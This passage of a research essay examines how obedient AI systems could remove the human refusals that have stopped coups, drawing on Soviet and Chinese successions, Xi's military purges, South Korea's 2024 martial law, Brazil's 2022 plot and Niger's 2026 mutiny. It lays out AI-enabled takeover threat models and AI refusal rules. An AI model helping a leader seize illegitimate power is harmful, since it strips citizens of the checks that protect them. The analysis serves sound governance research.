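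In 1953, Beria's own ministry supplied the Kremlin guards, so his rivals brought in army officers, including Marshal Georgy Zhukov. In 1976, the bodyguard commander, Wang Dongxing, sided with Hua Guofeng, Mao's successor. Each group needed only a few dozen armed men on the spot, so AI would have saved them little labour, but it could have changed whether those men were able to choose a side. If Beria's guards had been machines loyal to him, bringing a few officers into the building might not have been enough.

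Khrushchev's fall depended on the Central Committee's vote as well as on control of his guards. In 1957, a majority of the party's top leadership had tried to remove him, but he appealed to the larger Central Committee and won. Brezhnev's group secured the committee's support before moving against him in 1964, while the KGB chief, Vladimir Semichastny, controlled Khrushchev's guards and telephones. Svolik counts the result as a coup, although the committee formally approved it. No machine could have supplied that approval, from which officials across the country learned whom to obey. A leader with machines that obeyed him could have ignored the vote only if he no longer needed those officials.

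Beria's control of the security police frightened his colleagues into uniting against him. An official known to control the AI systems a leader depends on could expect the same reaction, so he would have to hide how much power he had.

Two of these struggles began when a dominant ruler died, and machines built to obey one man could make such moments more dangerous. If a ruler such as Xi, who turned 73 in 2026, died without settling who would inherit control of them, the people able to reassign that control might choose his successor.

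### The purges in China

Xi has spent the past few years removing the people best placed to threaten him. In *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) published a database of more than 100 senior officers who had been purged, or might have been, since 2022. They work with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute. According to KEYT, the database includes 36 generals and lieutenant generals who were officially purged and 65 officers who were missing or possibly purged. The purges had affected 52 percent of the army's 176 top posts.

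The most important targets belonged to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs and which commands the armed forces. The party expelled one of the commission's two vice-chairmen, He Weidong, in October 2025. On 28 August 2026, China removed the other, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that this left two active members of a body that once had seven. They were Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a general who helps run military discipline and joined the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, in October.

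On 21 September, the Politburo approved the expulsion of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the party. The official charges include taking huge bribes, being disloyal to the party and forming "self-serving cliques" (Xinhua, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military*, 2026). *Xi purges top generals for ‘disloyalty’* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the accusation of forming cliques and factions was unprecedented.

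The Central Committee confirmed the expulsions in late October. Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026) reports a record 33 expulsions and says analysts saw the purge as preparation for Xi to extend his rule. Sixteen of those expelled were military figures, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026). The committee's statement, People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), credits Xi's leadership with removing "serious dangers" from the party, the state and the military. It records 162 full members at the meeting. The party congress elected 205 in 2022, though some may have been absent for reasons other than a purge.

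In Svolik's terms, the purges could mean that Xi is an established autocrat who can dismiss any general without fear of the rest. Or China may still be a contested autocracy, and Xi acted because he believed that generals were organising against him. The charge of forming cliques fits a real plot, but it is also easy to bring against any general who has friends in the military. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, and CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* describes understanding of these events as "at best partial".

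If Xi already has nothing to fear from his colleagues, an AI-enabled takeover would have few checks left to remove, though machines that obey him could make his rule harder to reverse. If he is still vulnerable, he has a strong reason to want machine guards that cannot join a faction. He has consolidated power so far through investigators, prosecutors and party votes, which suggests that a determined leader can remove powerful generals without AI.

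The purges strengthened Xi's control of the army but also raised doubts about its readiness for war, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026). CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that in August, new generals had taken over important commands, but many other senior posts appeared to have acting or unconfirmed holders. If AI could do staff work, removing distrusted officers would harm readiness less, so further purges might become more attractive.

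### Divided control over AI

Some sceptics expect ruling parties to prevent this, because their leaders fear any source of power outside their control. China's Communist Party has long insisted that "the party commands the gun". Political commissars share authority with commanders throughout the army, so no single officer can easily lead a unit against the leadership. In 2024, China also broke up the force that combined its military space, cyber and information units, and put the parts directly under the Central Military Commission.

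The government took a similar approach to civilian AI. In 2023, seven agencies jointly issued rules that require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Developers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules mainly control the content of public chatbots' answers, and do not specify whom a military system should obey if the leader and the Politburo disagree.

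Dividing authority is a good defence against an insider. If different agencies ran the leader's guard, his communications and the capital's garrison on separate systems, a hidden loyalty in one system would not be enough for a coup. The party could also adapt Davidson's proposal for rival companies by letting one supplier's system shut down another's. These precautions would make the systems slower and more expensive, but Chinese leaders have accepted similar drawbacks in the army for decades.

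Divided agencies are a much weaker defence against the leader, because they all answer to him. Lianhe Zaobao reports that the army is extending the "chairman responsibility system", which gives Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, final authority over military affairs. To restrain him, other leaders would need a share of control over the machines, for example through a rule that autonomous forces in the capital could move only with the approval of several Politburo members. They would have to secure that control while they could still threaten to remove him.

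## Whether democratic safeguards depend on people who can refuse orders

In a democracy, courts, legislatures and voters already have a veto over the leader, whereas in China other leaders would have to create one. People who trust old democracies and people who expect AI to defeat them disagree about why those vetoes work. Seizures of power may fail because soldiers and officials refuse to carry them out, in which case replacing those people with obedient machines removes the safeguard. But the safeguard may survive automation if it comes from courts, elections and divided authority.

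The two explanations overlap, because a court ruling or a vote in parliament has no effect until somebody acts on it. It is more useful to ask which steps in real attempts would have gone differently if everyone below the leader had promptly obeyed. In South Korea in 2024 and Brazil in 2022–2023, elected presidents attempted executive takeovers and failed. Both are good cases for this question because courts have examined them in detail.

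### South Korea's six hours of martial law

Under President Yoon Suk Yeol, the opposition Democratic Party held 171 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly. A South Korean president can declare martial law in a war or a similar emergency, but must lift it if a majority of all members (151) demand it. To keep martial law in force, Yoon therefore had to prevent the Assembly from gathering 151 votes against it.

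The times below come from *A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea* and *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (2025), both by Yoomin Won, a law professor at Seoul National University.

| Time, 3–4 December 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:28 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television. Lawmakers and citizens head for the Assembly, where about 1,900 police block the entrances |
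| 10:46 p.m. | Army helicopters ask to cross Seoul's airspace. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refuses, because they will not clearly explain why |
| 11:25 p.m. | The army chief, Park An-su, becomes martial law commander. His first decree bans all political activity, including the Assembly's |
| 11:40 p.m. | The helicopters arrive at the Assembly, after Kim has refused them three times |
| About 12:45 a.m. | Soldiers break second-floor windows and climb in. Staff have barricaded the doors and spray them with fire extinguishers |
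| 1:01 a.m. | All 190 lawmakers present vote to end martial law. Soldiers soon begin to leave |
| 4:30 a.m. | The cabinet formally lifts martial law |

The senior commanders mostly obeyed. Yoon told Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the special warfare command, that the Assembly seemed to lack a quorum, and ordered him to break down the doors and drag everyone out, according to a translation of the Constitutional Court's verdict in The Korea Herald's *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*. A brigade commander testified that Kwak passed on the order by telephone between 12:50 and 1 a.m., as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*. The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, disputed this account of the order, claiming he had asked for the removal of "yowon", or personnel, which sounds like the Korean word for lawmakers (The Korea Times, 2025).

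Officers lower in the chain of command were less willing. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring the lawmakers out, but he told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge leading to the Assembly. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki had similar orders and did little to carry them out. The legal director of the army's 1st Corps advised that the martial law declaration was unconstitutional, and her corps sent no troops, while others did.

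Yoon's side also wanted to find and possibly arrest politicians, including the Assembly's speaker and the party leaders. The deputy head of the intelligence service ignored a request to help. The national police chief had ordered the blockade of the Assembly, but he testified that he decided not to arrest lawmakers because it felt wrong, according to Financial News (2025).

At the National Election Commission, soldiers took the phones of staff on duty and filmed the computer systems. All seven legal officers of the counterintelligence command objected to seizing the servers, and the soldiers left without taking them. A lawmaker quoted by The Korea Times (2024) credited members of the unit, saying they had "essentially refused orders".

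Civilians also played a large part. Thousands blocked military vehicles, helped lawmakers over the walls and filmed the soldiers, according to Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025).

### Which steps depended on refusal

Colonel Kim's refusals probably mattered most. Won estimates that they delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. The soldiers then took 65 minutes to break into the building, getting in 16 minutes before the vote. Without the delay, at the same pace, they would have been inside by about 12:05, nearly an hour before the vote, while lawmakers were still arriving.

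The police blockade is a different case, because the police mostly carried it out. According to Asia Business Daily's *On Martial Law Day, Police Blocked National Assembly*, a former police official testified that a legally trained deputy chief told colleagues the decree had legal force in an emergency, and that the Seoul police chief then gave the order by radio. Lawmakers still got in by climbing walls that the police had not fully covered. More police, or machines that watched the whole perimeter, could have stopped them even if officers had been no more willing to follow orders.

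Yoon himself may also have contributed to the soldiers' restraint. The judges who later sentenced him accepted that he had tried to keep physical force to a minimum and that hardly any troops carried live ammunition, according to Financial News (2026). But Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration* reports that an officer who overheard Yoon's calls testified that Yoon wanted the troops to shoot their way through the doors if necessary. The officer also said Yoon told them to keep trying even if the vote passed, because he could declare martial law two or three more times.

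That testimony is the best reason to doubt that the vote was enough on its own. The vote worked because soldiers and ministers treated it as final. ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* points out that in 1952 another South Korean president ignored an Assembly vote to lift martial law. But the rule still gave every hesitant soldier the same reason to stop at the same moment, which scattered refusals could not have done. Each soldier could expect the others to know about the vote because it was on live television. In terms of Singh's coordination game, the constitution supplied the signal.

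Observers have credited both institutions and individuals. The historian John Delury titled his account *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea* (2025), while the Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to the resistance of citizens and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. Given the timings above, the vote might well have failed without the refusals, which would themselves have had no obvious end point if the vote had not passed.

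### The trials

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024, a week after his party's boycott had defeated a first attempt, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him the following April. This part of the process also needed people to cooperate. When investigators came to arrest Yoon in January 2025, his security service blocked them, and they succeeded only on a second attempt, when most of the guards stood aside. Machines that obeyed only Yoon would not have done so. In July 2026, in the first of his cases to reach it, the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for offences that included using the guards to resist arrest (ABC News, *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026).

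In February 2026, a Seoul court sentenced former President Yoon Suk Yeol to life in prison for leading an insurrection. *Former President Yoon Suk Yeol Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Leading Insurrection* (2026) lists the other sentences, including 30 years for Kim Yong-hyun and 12 for the national police chief, who refused to arrest lawmakers but was still held responsible for the blockade. In September, five military commanders received between 9 and 18 years, The Korea Times reports in *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

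The courts also convicted Yoon of trying to create a pretext by sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea. An appeal court reduced his sentence for this from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The appeal ruling on his life sentence is due on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors want the death penalty, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

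It has been hard to decide, even in court, who obeyed and who refused. The defence ministry honoured 15 service members for refusing or delaying unlawful orders, and Colonel Cho became famous for stopping his troops at the bridge. One special prosecutor declined to charge him because he had been passive or had refused. In August 2026, a second charged him with taking part in the insurrection. Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports the allegation that he sent troops towards the Assembly with batons and did not immediately withdraw them when told to remove lawmakers. Cho's lawyers say he first took the deployment for a surprise counter-terrorism drill and then held his troops back on purpose. His trial opened in November. If he is convicted, officers in a future crisis may conclude that they have little to gain by refusing once they have begun to obey.

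### Brazil's reluctant commanders

In Brazil, the decisive refusals came before any troops moved. Jair Bolsonaro lost the October 2022 presidential election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The Supreme Federal Court later found that Bolsonaro and his allies had plotted to stay in power.

On 7 December 2022, Bolsonaro discussed a draft decree with the commanders of the army and navy. It would have used emergency powers to overturn the election result. A week later, the defence minister, Paulo Sérgio Nogueira, presented a version to the commanders of all three services. The head of the air force, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior, testified that he asked whether it meant the elected president would not take office, and then refused to accept the document. The army commander, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, also refused to take part.

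Baptista Junior said that the army commander, Freire Gomes, told Bolsonaro he would have to arrest him if he went ahead, but Freire Gomes remembered only warning the president that he could face legal consequences. Baptista Junior also testified that the navy commander, Almir Garnier, offered to put his forces at Bolsonaro's disposal. Garnier denied it, but the court convicted him and sentenced him to 24 years.

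Without the army's support, the plotters did not issue the decree. Lula took office on 1 January 2023. A week later, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed the presidential palace, Congress and the Supreme Court, hoping the army would step in, but it did not.

In September 2025, four of the five judges on a Supreme Court panel voted to convict Bolsonaro of crimes including an attempted coup, and the court sentenced him to 27 years and three months. The fifth judge, Luiz Fux, voted to acquit him. By the end of the year, the court had convicted 29 people, including Nogueira, other generals, and special forces officers linked to a plan to kill Lula and a Supreme Court judge.

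### What two failures cannot show

The refusals came from different levels of the chain of command. In South Korea, senior commanders obeyed, but officers below them delayed. In Brazil, two of the three service chiefs refused, although some of their subordinates were prepared to go much further.

Replacing Colonel Cho's soldiers with machines would have removed a check in Seoul, but automating Brazil's army would not have removed Freire Gomes, who could have refused to commit an automated army just as he refused to commit a human one. To get around him, Bolsonaro would have needed machines that took orders directly from the president, or time to appoint a more willing commander. So who has authority to give machines orders matters at least as much as how many soldiers they replace.

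Both cases are failed takeovers, however, which makes them a poor sample for working out why takeovers fail. Some officers probably delay carrying out orders in successful takeovers too. If officers refused orders in, say, nine out of ten failed attempts and eight out of ten successful ones, a refusal would be weak evidence about the outcome. In Peru in 1992, President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress with the army's support, and neither legislators nor judges could stop him. That fits the view that armed support decides these contests, but Peru's democracy was only 12 years old at the time.

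Another weakness is that much of the evidence comes from suspects or people who wanted to look good. Nearly all the possible causes were also present at once. *South Korea's Impeachment Tests* (Kwak 2025) lists brave citizens, hesitant troops, determined lawmakers and votes from both parties, and nobody can tell which of these were necessary. South Korea and Brazil are not among the oldest democracies either. Both left military rule in the 1980s, so they had passed Svolik's threshold of about two decades, but many of their officers and politicians could remember dictatorship. That memory may have made people quicker to resist, and a country without it might react more slowly.

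At least in these two cases, refusal was necessary, or close to it, and it worked through institutions that told people what they should refuse. This weakens the case for trusting institutions alone more than it weakens concerns about automation.

### What machines had replaced by late 2026

No large democracy had replaced a substantial part of its army or civil service with machines by late 2026. Officials and soldiers used AI widely, but mainly to write, search and analyse, so they could still refuse orders. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened a chatbot service called GenAI.mil to about three million military and civilian staff. In an earlier British government trial, 20,000 civil servants reported that an AI assistant saved them an average of 26 minutes a day.

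Armies have automated parts of surveillance, targeting and drone flight. A 2023 Pentagon directive required designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also required senior officials to review many new types, but it did not require a person to approve every strike. Forethought noted in 2025 that designers built military AI only to follow instructions and left human operators responsible for using it legally. If an army later removed the operators without changing the design, nobody would be left to refuse orders.

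It still took people to occupy a parliament, arrest its members, hold back a crowd, sign warrants and certify elections. On this evidence, the main safeguard against a violent takeover, people's ability to refuse orders, was intact.

The Korean case suggests, though, that this safeguard could fail first in office work. Several of the most useful refusals that night came from people doing desk work. A colonel withheld a flight clearance, lawyers objected to a search, and an intelligence official refused to help find people on a list. Software could take over tasks like these long before robots could storm a building.

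Suppose a plan has to pass through 30 officials, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of blocking it. The chance that at least one blocks it is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 percent. If obedient software replaced 20 of them, the chance would fall to 40 percent. Real officials influence one another, so the chance could fall more gradually or more suddenly. A single refusal often only causes a delay, though in Seoul a delay was enough to stop the plan.

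Automation can also work against a plotter. A clearance system that rejected every flight that lacked a stated purpose would have refused the helicopters, as Colonel Kim did, and threats could not have changed its decision. But it would have protected the Assembly only if no one on Yoon's side could override it.

### Whether an AI system could refuse

Anthropic has tried to give its Claude models some of the discretion that human staff have. In January 2026 it published a constitution that describes how it wants Claude to behave, and which it uses in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help with them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate, Claude should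 consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the people involved are acting openly. Helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things that Claude must never do, whatever the argument.

In the same document, Anthropic asks Claude to put a high priority on not undermining legitimate human oversight, since its values might be flawed in ways that nobody has noticed. Anthropic reconciles the two by treating Claude as a conscientious objector. It may decline to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage its work or escape control to stop someone else. Colonel Kim did roughly the same when he withheld his approval and did nothing more.

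OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. It now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people want, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. None of the five headings mentions illegitimate power. If a president's staff gave the instructions, whether a model refused would depend almost entirely on the boundaries. In the 2025 version, OpenAI ruled out the use of its models for mass surveillance or for eroding participation in civic life, and committed to these principles in all deployments, which would include government ones.

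Anthropic's constitution covers only the general-access Claude models, and the company makes some specialised models that do not fully fit the constitution. In June 2025, Anthropic announced versions for US national security agencies and advertised that they refused less often when handling classified material. This does not show that they would help with a coup. But the systems most useful to a plotter would be in armies, police forces and ministries, where the public rules are least certain to apply. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also shows that a government may punish a supplier for insisting on limits.

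Some people object to letting AI systems refuse orders, because a system that decides which orders are lawful takes on a political authority that no one elected it to hold, and so, less directly, does the company that trained it. Forethought wants autonomous military systems to be able to refuse orders that a commander insists are legal, but expects people to be reluctant to trust them with this. It also warns that a leader could use AI to write justifications that persuade the systems to take part in a coup.

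The objection is stronger when thousands of machines run the same model. On the night of 3 December, Korean officers and officials reached different conclusions about the same decree, so no single person's view of the law settled the matter. The machines would probably all respond to a decree in the same way. If that response was wrong, the whole force might help a usurper or stand idle in a real emergency.

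A narrower, fixed rule never to obstruct the legislature would avoid some of these problems. Whether South Korea faced an emergency was partly a political question, which an AI system would have had no special standing to answer. But Won explains that even valid martial law there allows special measures against the press, public gatherings, the executive and the courts, but none against the Assembly. An AI system with this rule could therefore have refused the orders without judging whether there was an emergency. If the legislature wrote the rule and several branches of government had to agree to change it, neither the developer nor the president would control it.

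Such a rule would cover soldiers at the doors of a parliament, but not a leader who weakens the courts through a series of lawful appointments. It could also fail if the operation were split into separate orders. Cho says he first thought he was taking part in a drill. A machine told only to secure a bridge, jam a frequency or hold a corridor might have no information about what the other machines were doing.

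## How AI reaches weak states and what foreign sponsors add

Fragile states build almost no advanced AI, so a company or government abroad usually decides what their systems can do and whose instructions they follow. The argument that these states face the risk first also depends on timing. A colonel planning a coup gains most if powerful AI reaches him before his government has learned to guard against it, and much less if both get it at the same time or if neither has the people and equipment to use it.

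### Four routes into a weak state

A plotter or a government can subscribe to a commercial AI service, download an open-weight model, buy a finished system from a foreign state or its companies, or have a foreign sponsor or military contractor run one for them.

| Route | What the user still has to supply | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial service | An internet connection and a way to pay | The company, or the government of its home country |
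| Open-weight model | Computers, electricity and people who can run them | Nobody, once the user has a copy |
| Sale by a foreign state or its companies | Operators, data and maintenance, unless the contract includes them | The seller, if the system needs its updates, parts or connections |
| System run by a sponsor or contractor | Little beyond access to sites and data | The sponsor, at any time |

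Commercial AI services are the easiest option to get, but access to them is also the easiest to lose. A plotter's requests pass through the company's computers, where someone may notice them, and a government can cut off access by shutting down the internet in a crisis. An open-weight model running on the plotter's own computers avoids both problems but is somewhat less capable.

In 2026, the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that in October the strongest, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had hacking abilities that closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. In a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the gap was about seven months. On a broader index of capabilities, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May. This was slightly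 longer than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Users can also remove an open model's safeguards.

A half-year lag between closed and open-weight models protects only the institutions that repair their systems in that time. Suppose closed models can find a type of software flaw from January and open-weight models can find it from July. A bank that fixes the flaw by March is safe from anyone using an open-weight model to find it, but a ministry that takes until the following January is exposed for six months. Fragile states have more institutions that make repairs this slowly, so the claim that AI will arrive before defences is most convincing for hacking. Hacking matters less where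 the army runs on radios and personal ties, because hackers have little to attack there.

### What a user needs besides a model

Most of the world's computing power for AI is in the United States and China. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. All other countries shared the remaining 10 percent or so.

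This prevents a fragile state from training a frontier model but not from running one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, just enough to hold it. Such a server costs a few hundred thousand dollars. A government could afford several, but a group of captains would struggle to buy one secretly. One server can handle only a limited number of users, so a small staff might use it for advice, but it could not run a country's administration.

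Electricity can be a harder constraint than chips. Niger imported about 70 percent of its electricity from Nigeria until 2023, when Nigeria cut the supply to punish the coup's leaders. A government or faction also needs engineers to maintain the AI system, and cameras, radios or weapons for the system to control. Data may be the scarcest requirement. Face recognition is of little use without a database of faces, and software cannot track an army's supplies if the army records them on paper.

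Political scientists have long found that armies acquire technology faster than they learn to use it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that a military innovation spreads slowly if it is expensive or requires organisations to change how they work. His cases range from aircraft carriers to suicide bombing, which is cheap but spread mainly among newer groups because older ones had established ways of fighting. Much of AI is similar, since models are getting cheaper faster than it is getting easier to reorganise an army around them.

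Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli made a similar argument about drones in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), pointing to the industry, organisation and infrastructure that advanced drones need. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) applies the point to AI. They reason that as AI makes predictions easier to produce, good data and human judgement about goals become more valuable. A divided army with poor records is short of both the data and the judgement.

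The research might underestimate how fast AI will spread, because AI can supply some of the skill that users of older technologies had to have themselves. For example, users can ask a model how to maintain it. Suppliers can also send the missing experts, which speeds up adoption but leaves the buyer dependent on the supplier.

### Exports of surveillance and armed drones

Surveillance is the best-documented part of this trade. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues, covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021 in which 136 countries imported AI. China was the largest exporter of face recognition, with 201 deals, followed by the United States with 128.

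Beraja and colleagues also found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They found no similar bias in China's exports of other advanced technologies or in American exports of AI. This suggests that the buyers wanted something particular from Chinese surveillance products, rather than simply more Chinese technology or more AI. The finding does not show whether the buyer or the seller started the negotiations.

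The study also found that these imports coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' institutions. It is unclear which caused which, because a government that already plans to repress its opponents has reason to buy cameras first. A count of deals also doesn't show whether the equipment worked, and it misses secret contracts.

Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied it in 63 countries and American ones in 32. The index includes many rich democracies and does not separate lawful policing from abuse, so it measures how far the tools had spread but is little help in estimating how many governments used them to keep power. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied.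 If the report was right, Huawei provided not only equipment but also skills that the security services lacked.

Armed drones have spread in a similar way. *Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022), by Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann, traces which countries acquired them between 1994 and 2019. Only three countries had them before China began exporting them in 2011, and 18 more obtained them by 2019. China's exports helped non-democracies in particular, because the United States had restricted its own sales. Turkey has since become another major exporter, and the juntas of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger all fly its Bayraktar drones. Most armed drones still depend on human operators, so these figures are evidence about how fast a government can buy new weapons, but only weak evidence about the spread of AI.

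### The mutiny in Niger

On the night of 28–29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger attacked the government, and a foreign force helped defeat them. General Abdourahamane Tiani had taken power in a July 2023 coup, promising to do better against jihadist insurgents. But deaths from terrorism rose by 94 percent in 2024, to 930, according to the Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger* (2026).

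The mutineers were mostly young special forces soldiers from the regions with the worst fighting. Soldiers had long complained about patronage, inadequate equipment and a lack of air support, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Real Coup in Niger Was Algeria's* (2026). They also resented the presidential guard, which Tiani had commanded for twelve years. allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026) reports that since the coup the guard had received the best equipment and the safest postings.

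There were warnings before Niger's August mutiny. Salah Ben Hammou writes in allAfrica that in 2025, soldiers at a garrison in Termit mutinied over living conditions and shortages, and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. According to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026), an attack in the southern Dosso region reportedly killed at least 18 soldiers about a week before the August mutiny.

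These grievances are inferred. AFP's *Niger mutiny suppressed, but questions remain over junta's cohesion* (2026) notes that the mutineers never made a public statement, so outsiders cannot be sure whether they wanted better conditions or to replace Tiani. The Egmont Institute thinks their targets (the palace, the state broadcaster and the airport) suggest a coup attempt, but adds that their aims may have changed during the night.

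Shooting began around midnight or 1 a.m. at Base 101, a military air base beside the international airport in Niamey, the capital. The mutineers took officers hostage and captured at least parts of the base. Others tried to enter the presidential palace, 12 kilometres away, but the guard drove them back. Steptoe, a law firm that published a risk analysis, thinks there may have been hundreds of attackers.

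Niger's state television went off the air on Saturday morning. *Niger Junta Regains Control As Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace* (Ehigiator, 2026) reports that it returned at about 10 a.m., after just over an hour, while *Mutiny of 29 August in Niger* (Timbuktu Institute, 2026) describes an interruption of several hours. During the crisis, the army used social media to ask people to stay calm and not share unverified information, but contradictory rumours still spread. When the broadcaster returned, it carried the defence minister's statement and later showed dozens of captured soldiers.

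The mutineers did not take full control of the stations, and they broadcast nothing of their own. This was a serious failure if Singh is right that a coup depends on convincing other officers that it will succeed. The mutineers hoped that other units would join them, but none did, according to RFI's *des forces spéciales de l’armée nigérienne à l’Africa Corps russe* (2026). The Egmont Institute reports that reinforcements from outside the capital set off too late or were stopped on the way. In 2023, by contrast, Tiani's side won over prominent figures in the security forces within about a day.

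### What the Russians changed

The mutineers still held Base 101, which was the headquarters of Africa Corps in Niger. Africa Corps is a paramilitary force under the Russian defence ministry that replaced the Wagner mercenary group. Analysts estimate that it had 200 to 300 personnel in Niger. Russia's ambassador said the base's commanders asked Africa Corps for help. Africa Corps attacked from the ground and the air alongside the presidential guard. Egmont Institute reports that its kamikaze drones, which explode on their targets, hit the remaining mutineers hard and hastened their surrender. By Saturday evening, the guard and the Russians had retaken the base. AsiaOne's *Dozens of soldiers killed or arrested after an apparent mutiny* (2026) reports that senior officers then visited Africa Corps to thank it.

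The regime's other partners did less or acted later. Niger reportedly asked Burkina Faso for help under a mutual defence agreement and got none, according to Steptoe. Algeria's defence ministry said on Sunday that it had sent two fighter jet patrols at Niger's request, according to APS's *On instructions of President Tebboune, Algeria dispatches two fighter jet patrols*. The Egmont Institute says four jets reached the base on Monday. President Abdelmadjid Tebboune confirmed the deployment in October, according to Europa Press' *El presidente argelino confirma que envió apoyo militar a Níger* (2026). Going by these dates, Algeria's jets did not decide the outcome of the first attack, though they may have deterred a second.

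It is harder to judge how much the Russians affected the outcome. ABC News' *Russia cements its role as Africa junta protector* (2026) cites analysts who said either side could have won the fight for the base until the Russians stepped in, because the mutineers were numerous and determined. But the guard had already saved the palace, the government had regained control of television, and the mutineers' reinforcements had not come. Without the Russians, the mutineers might have held the base for longer and given hesitant units more time to join, but they would still have had to take the rest of the capital.

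A sponsor's willingness to fight can matter more than how many troops it has. During the 2023 coup, France had about 1,500 soldiers in Niger and the United States had about 1,100, but neither force fought to save the elected president. In 2026, a Russian force less than a fifth the size of the French one did fight for Tiani. A foreign soldier has little reason to wait and see which side Nigerien officers will join, because his orders and career depend on another country. In Singh's coordination game, he therefore plays much the same part as a loyal machine would, although his own government can tell him to stop.

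AI seems to have had no part in any of this. The analyses of the mutiny published by the Egmont Institute, the Timbuktu Institute, Steptoe and AFP don't mention it. The kamikaze drones are not evidence of AI either, since a human can pilot them. According to The Sahel Brief's *Sahel Morning Brief* (2026), the weapons the government said it had seized were conventional, including rifles, rocket launchers, a mortar and armed pick-up trucks.

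The drones also illustrate the difference between access and use. Base 101 housed Niger's own military aircraft and drones, according to Reuters' *Niger says it regains control of airbase after soldiers mutiny* (2026). The mutineers occupied the base for most of a day, but accounts of the fighting mention only drones used against them.

### How often foreign backing decides coups

Nobody has a reliable count of the coups in which foreign backing decided the outcome, because sponsors hide their role and threatened rulers have reason to invent foreign plots. Counting every accusation would overstate foreign involvement. According to The Sahel Brief, Niger's government accused France after the mutiny of leading a "vast network of connivance", which France dismissed as fantasy.

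Declassified archives provide better evidence about the United States. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), Lindsey O'Rourke counts 64 secret American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War, including election interference and aid to rebels as well as coups. About 39 percent brought the American-backed side to power. That figure does not show how many would have succeeded without American help, since a sponsor may choose plotters who were already likely to win.

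Foreign sponsors can affect the risk of a coup without joining a plot. Clayton Thyne's study of American policy towards Latin America from 1960 to 1999 found that hostile signals from the United States made coups against a government more likely and supportive signals made them less likely. *When Human Capital Threatens the Capitol* (2017), by Jesse Dillon Savage and Jonathan Caverley, found that American training of foreign officers was associated with roughly twice the risk of a military-backed coup. The paper suggests that training gives officers skills and standing that the ruler cannot easily take away. A supplier that teaches an army to use AI could create the same problem without wanting a coup.

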